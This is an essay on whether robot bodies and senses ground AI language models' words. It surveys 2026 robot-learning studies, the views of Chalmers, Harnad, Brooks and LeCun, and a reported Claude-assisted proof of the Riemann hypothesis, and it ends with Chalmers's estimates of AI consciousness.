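Nouns are perhaps the wrong place to look for the contribution of a body, since a picture can show what a cup is. Verbs such as "push" and "flip" are better candidates. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, took 27,271 recordings of a robot arm under human control, with 17 verbs in their descriptions, and estimated how much the recordings reveal about the verb. The measure is mutual information,

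$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the verb $Y$, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains when one knows $X$. For $X$ they used the arm's movement, the first and last pictures of the scene, or both.

The movement added 0.059 bits of information beyond the pictures, while the pictures added 0.282 bits beyond the movement. The movement added nothing for "fold", because a folded cloth is easy to recognise. About two thirds of its contribution came from "move" and "put", which can leave a scene looking much the same. This gives some support to the view that part of a verb's meaning lies in how an action unfolds. It is weaker evidence that a model needs a body, because Li and colleagues compared the movement with only two still pictures. A model with no arm might have got much of the same information from a video.

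Li and colleagues also found that the usual ways of turning movements into tokens, including RT-2's bins, lose information about verbs. The tokens preserve numerical accuracy, but a small numerical difference can change which verb fits. The team therefore trained new tokens from which a frozen VLM had to reconstruct the instruction. One token came to stand almost exclusively for flipping. In 96 simulated attempts, a robot model with these tokens succeeded 71.9% of the time, against 42.7% with tokens of the same design but no language training. The gain is large, though the model was small and the tests covered only four tasks. Again, the robot's performance improved, but because the VLM was frozen, its understanding of "flip" shaped the movement tokens without being changed by them.

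*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does let a robot's movements change the words its model uses. Some robots write a short description of each step before taking it, and a robot can succeed at the task while its descriptions are wrong. Wulff and colleagues trained a separate network to score how well a description fits the picture and the movement, then used the scores to train the vision-language model that writes the descriptions. On a task of pushing blocks around a table, the results were comparable to those of ordinary training on human-written descriptions. This shows that movement can help train a model's language, but not yet that it adds anything human-written descriptions don't.

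### Are these faults of particular models and datasets?

Developers can reply that their critics have mostly found bad habits learned from narrow data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, where they changed the object, the destination or the scene of LIBERO tasks, one at a time. π0.5's success rate fell from 94.0% on the original tasks to 39.0% on the changed ones, and GR00T N1.7's fell from 94.6% to 13.0%. But the failure rate is not fixed, since π0.5's predecessor, π0, succeeded on only 8.5% of the changed tasks. Another model, APT, had learned to use the words where they mattered in training. Of its 195 successes on the changed tasks, 187 came from the one scene that its training had paired with ten different instructions.

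High scores on reworded instructions are much weaker evidence. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a different model but cautions that this does not show that the model understands all variations in language. Rewording leaves the goal unchanged, so a robot that ignored the instruction would pass too. π0.7's improvement over π0.5 in unfamiliar kitchens is more convincing, because a kitchen allows many different tasks and a robot cannot tell from the picture alone which one a person wants.

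Giving the words more weight does not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the instruction's influence on π0.5, success on the changed tasks rose only from 39.0% to 41.4%, and success on the original ones fell from 94.0% to 81.4%. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) proposes that an instruction can trigger a familiar movement without the model locating the named object in the picture, so strengthening the instruction may strengthen that shortcut as well.

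Zhang and colleagues had more success by moving the arm instead of changing the policy. They noticed that the robots often went to the wrong object but could still handle the right one. When they brought the gripper close to the correct object and let π0.5 take over, its grasping success on eight changed tasks rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. Their full system uses a separate module to find the named object, guides the arm towards it and then returns control to the policy. On a real robot, it raised success with new combinations and unfamiliar objects from 15% to 90%.

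This result is very useful for getting a robot to fetch the right cup, but it counts against the claim that robot training grounds words. The policy supplied the skill, but an object detector had to connect the word to the thing. Zhang and colleagues also note that training on robot data, which is far less varied than web data, can weaken the grounding that a VLM already had.

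## How do Chalmers and the embodiment sceptics judge such systems?

The weak grounding in present robot models matters less to Chalmers than to his opponents. He doesn't believe a system needs senses or a body to think, and he argues that engineers could supply them if it did.

### Thinking without ever having sensed

Chalmers bases the first argument on what he calls a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a man who comes into existence floating in the air, sees and feels nothing, and still affirms that he exists. This man is close to a pure thinker but not quite one, because his eyes are only covered. There has probably never been a human pure thinker. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention as an example, had touch, taste and smell, and a person born with no senses at all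 would very likely never learn to think.

Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless something defeats the inference. The inference would fail, for example, if we discovered that thinking has a hidden nature that includes sensing, much as we discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers considers several possible defeaters and finds that each supports a claim about some thoughts but not about all. For example, Hilary Putnam's arguments make it plausible that nobody can have the concept *water* without some connection to water, but they don't show that the concept *two* requires a connection to anything. Chalmers calls his own arguments quick and far from conclusive.

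A sceptic could reply that when we imagine the machine working on its proof, we attribute to it our own concept of number, which we got from counting fingers and apples. Chalmers's fallback is that even if human thinking turns out to have such a hidden nature, a machine that met every other condition for thought would be doing something on a par with thinking. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether to call this thinking.

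Chalmers concedes, however, that a pure thinker could not fully have the concepts *red*, *loud* or *painful*. It arguably could not fully have *walking* or *dancing* either, and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. Space is a harder case, but Chalmers is inclined to think that part of our concept of it comes from perception, so a pure thinker would have only a mathematical version. It could describe the surface of a cup with equations, but it could not think of a particular cup as "that cup".

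An LLM is better off than a pure thinker, because it receives text. Chalmers compares it to a pure thinker that can also hold a conversation, and he thinks conversation would fill some of the gaps in its understanding. People who have never met Barack Obama can think about him because a chain of speakers and writers connects them to him. Chalmers argues that a thinker with only text could refer to Obama or to water in the same way. It would still understand "red" only in part, like someone who has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

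Harnad rejects this step. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, he argues that grounding always works from the bottom up. A definition can teach someone a new word only if they already know what the words in it refer to. He and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network linking each defining word to the word it defines. They found that the smallest set of words from which all the others could be learned through definitions alone has about 1,000 members. Someone who has learned those words by interacting with the things they refer to can, in principle, learn the rest from books. An LLM has learned no words that way, so Harnad considers it completely ungrounded.

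The two disagree about whose connection to the world counts. Chalmers thinks it is enough that the linguistic community connects "Obama" to Obama, while Harnad wants the learner to have connections of its own. The example is persuasive because people often borrow names this way, but they already know what a person is when they do, and Chalmers doesn't show that a system could borrow its whole vocabulary at once. However, Harnad says that words such as "if" have a use but no referent, and so need no grounding. This gives some support to the possibility of an ungrounded machine that thinks only about logic and arithmetic.

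### Are image files and motor tokens senses and a body?

Chalmers's second argument is that AI systems are already gaining the senses and bodies that language models lack. He uses the name LLM+ for a language model with added capacities, such as image processing, control of a body, or just the ability to run code. He says that models that use camera images to control a robot have elements of both sensory and bodily grounding. He names Gato as an example of generality, and says that Perceiver IO, a network that handles many kinds of input and output, arguably has senses and embodiment already. This sets a low bar for both. He does not discuss PaLM-E or RT-2. He also thinks a virtual body can support thought as well as a physical one can, so a simulated arm in a simulated kitchen would be enough.

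Chalmers also thinks the step from text to action is short. He cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which models trained on text about colours or directions arranged them in almost the same pattern as models that also had images. Other researchers needed only brief training to adapt what a model had learned from text to controlling a body. Chalmers suggests that text may supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought disembodied AI lacked. The robot experiments partly support this. Training on text and web images helped PaLM-E to plan and RT-2 to choose the right object, but RT-2 learned no new motions from it.

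On Chalmers's view, senses need not make a model better at answering written questions. GPT-4 scored about the same on standard examinations with and without image training, and he expects no significant difference between two powerful models if the text given to one contains everything in the other's images. If a robot-trained model did no better on questions about mugs and wet cloths than a model given the same information in writing, Chalmers would not be surprised, and he could still allow that the robot-trained model had a fuller concept of a mug. A comparison of scores can therefore support the weak thesis, but equal scores would not refute it.

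This leads him to a puzzle. A patch of a photograph 16 pixels square, showing the side of a red cup, is 768 numbers to a computer, three for each pixel. Someone could type out the same numbers and give them to a text-only model. Why should the image file give one model the concept *red* if the typed numbers don't give it to the other? The human brain processes pictures and language in completely different ways, but these models process them in much the same way. Chalmers sees three possible answers:

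1. Neither model can have sensory concepts or experiences.
2. Both can, at least when the text-only model is working on a written version of an image.
3. Only the model with images can, because images and text play different roles in it.

Chalmers leaves the question open but leans towards the second answer. If that answer is right, a camera makes less difference than it seems, and a robot model has no special claim to the concept *red*. Chalmers can accept this because he thinks the original argument fails anyway. Someone who relies on robots to rebut the embodiment objection needs the third answer to be right. That answer is more plausible for a robot than for a chatbot, since the picture of a cup can determine where the robot's hand should go.

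Harnad would accept neither the file nor the typed numbers. In an exchange on his blog, *Doing and Feeling*, he shows Anthropic's model Claude a geometric diagram and remarks that the image processing of LLMs is still rudimentary, "and of course it is blind". Better models can overcome the first complaint but not the second, which does not concern performance.

Harnad still asks for a robot that could pass his Total Turing Test. His 2025 paper, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, stresses the motor side. To ground "cup", a learner has to find out by trial and error what to do with cups, and be corrected by the results when it treats a vase as one. Taking in pictures and naming them is not enough. The paper gives no verdict on any existing robot model, but RT-2 learned from people's successes and so skipped the trial and error. A method like RECAP comes closer to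 this kind of learning, though the robots that use it are still very far from human capacities.

Harnad also thinks a robot differs in kind from a chatbot. In the Chinese room, Searle can carry out a conversation program by hand without understanding the conversation. He could not do everything a robot does this way, because seeing and grasping are physical processes, not steps in a program. By this reasoning a virtual body adds nothing, since a simulated arm is just more program, and Harnad and Chalmers directly disagree on this point. RT-2 is an awkward case for Harnad because its camera and motors are physical, but everything between the image file and the movement tokens is calculation that a person could do on paper, given enough time.

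The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked on embodied intelligence for forty years and whose company makes warehouse robots, lists VLAs among the field's current "darling technologies" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He distinguishes a situated robot, which responds to what is happening around it, from an embodied one, whose actions immediately change what it feels. A talking robot face that reacts to people is situated but hardly embodied. Brooks thinks that current training methods for walking and handling objects ignore the forces and inertias of a real body, or try to cancel them out, and so produce robots that are merely situated. RT-2's format fits this description well, because its eight numbers set where the hand goes and how far the gripper closes, but not how hard to push. However, this is a design choice, since Gato's tokens could represent motor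 torque.

Enactivists object that a robot could satisfy Brooks and still have nothing at stake. It might feel the weight of a full cup and adjust its grip, but it doesn't need the drink to survive. Chalmers replies to enactivism as he does to other candidates for the hidden nature of thinking: perhaps some thinking requires bodily action, but arithmetic does not. This answers the claim that all thinking requires bodily action, but not the question of why a cup should matter to a robot.

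Chalmers comes closest to that question when he discusses unified agency. He grants that language models take on many characters and often seem to have no stable goals, and he suggests modelling a single creature, such as one mouse, from its perceptions and actions. A good enough model would seek food as a mouse does. Enactivists will say that food matters to the mouse because it has to stay alive, and that the model only copies the resulting behaviour. Those who think that something can be at stake only for a system made of living tissue will say the same of any robot, while Chalmers holds that how the parts are connected matters, not what they are made of.

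### General intelligence

LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A world model in his sense learns enough about physics and cause and effect to predict what an action will do. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, whereas no company has a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do tasks without training (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). At the end of November, he again argued that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*, 2026).

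Unlike Harnad, he wants a system to predict the physical world, and it might learn much of this ability from video. An arm is not enough to meet this standard either. Gato had one, but it was not trained to predict what its camera would show next. The image generator that supplies π0.7 with pictures of the near future is closer to what he describes.

Ten days before that November report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, a system with no body, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification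 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude far outpaced him towards the end. The hypothesis specifies where certain zeros of a function lie. An unreleased research version of Claude had earlier raised the share of them proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%, though Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

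The proof is very hard to reconcile with Browning and LeCun's 2022 claim that a system trained on language gets a shallow understanding of everything. It doesn't contradict LeCun's present position. In Seoul he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. "Predictable" poorly describes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years, but the proof doesn't affect his point about driving.

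The result is also weaker evidence about the senses than about the body, because Claude accepts images as well as text. Claude learned its mathematics from people who had bodies, so its success cannot show that mathematics would have arisen without bodies. But it does show that a system without a body can go beyond those people in mathematics. Lean checks only that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones by the rules, not whether the system understands the proof. Harnad could therefore call this the purest case of manipulating symbols without knowing what they are about. For Chalmers, the system is close to the machine he imagined proving theorems about primes.

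In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks accepts that language models succeeded without a body or any of the experience of the world that everyone had thought necessary, but he doubts that today's humanoid robots will learn dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand.

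Brooks also suggests why learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, pictures and text but may not work for touch. For those three, engineers had long known how to record and transmit the signal in a form that people could use, and the learning systems started from that form. Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch and playing it back. Most companies train their humanoid robots on video or on demonstrations by remote control, which leave out nearly all of what the fingers feel. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands beyond 2036.

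π0.7's skill at folding laundry looks like a counterexample, but it is not a very good one. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels and T-shirts takes little force and that a robot can judge its grip by eye. Plugging in an Ethernet cable depends more on feel, and there even the best method in Meituan's report still failed fairly often. π0.7 did tidy kitchens it had never seen, which is more than Brooks's talk of "humanoid theater" suggests. But Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, sets a harder test, a robot that can get around almost any American home with its steps and clutter, and he says no laboratory has demonstrated one.

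If an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before any robot could reliably help an old person out of bed, it would have an odd mix of abilities for a general intelligence. That mix would roughly match Chalmers's list of what a pure thinker can and cannot do, since a pure thinker is capable of abstract thought but lacks bodily skill. It would also fit what LeCun and Brooks say about the physical world. They disagree with Chalmers much less about this mix of abilities than about what to call understanding.

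### Consciousness

Chalmers considers six reasons to doubt that language models are conscious, one of which is that they lack senses and a body. The others are that they lack biology, models of the world and of themselves, feedback loops in their processing, a global workspace (a central store that shares information between the parts of a mind) and unified agency. He calls every objection except perhaps biology temporary, because engineers can work on building what is missing. His lecture slides also describe the objection about senses and embodiment as contentious.

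To illustrate how the doubts add up, he supposes at least a one-in-three chance that each of the six is necessary for consciousness. If they were independent, the chance that a system lacking all six is conscious would be at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.088$$

or just under 9%. The same arithmetic gives an idea of what a robot body is worth. If a body removed the doubt about senses and left the other five, the figure would rise to $(2/3)^5 \approx 0.132$, or about 13%. Chalmers warns against taking such numbers seriously, and the six are certainly not independent. Still, on assumptions like his, connecting an LLM to a camera and an arm changes the answer only a little.

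Chalmers says it would be reasonable to put the chance above 50% that within a decade there will be LLM+ systems with not just a body but all these properties except biology, and with behaviour that seems comparable to that of animals we take to be conscious. He puts the chance that such systems would be conscious at 50% or more, so the chance of both is at least 25%. In his November 2022 slides, he had put it at over 20%, and in July 2023 he added that his predictions might be somewhat conservative, given how fast AI was advancing.

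Chalmers chose as his milestone a system with a virtual body and the capacities of a mouse. Brooks also lists a mouse-level AI system, which he expects no earlier than 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, since the decade Chalmers gives runs into the early 2030s, but Brooks also requires the system to have an ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another.

Much of the remaining doubt is about biology, which no robot can settle. Chalmers cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Harnad treats feeling as a separate problem from grounding, although he thinks understanding a sentence involves both. He argues that even if an all-knowing being assured us that a robot with full human capacities feels, we would still not know how or why.
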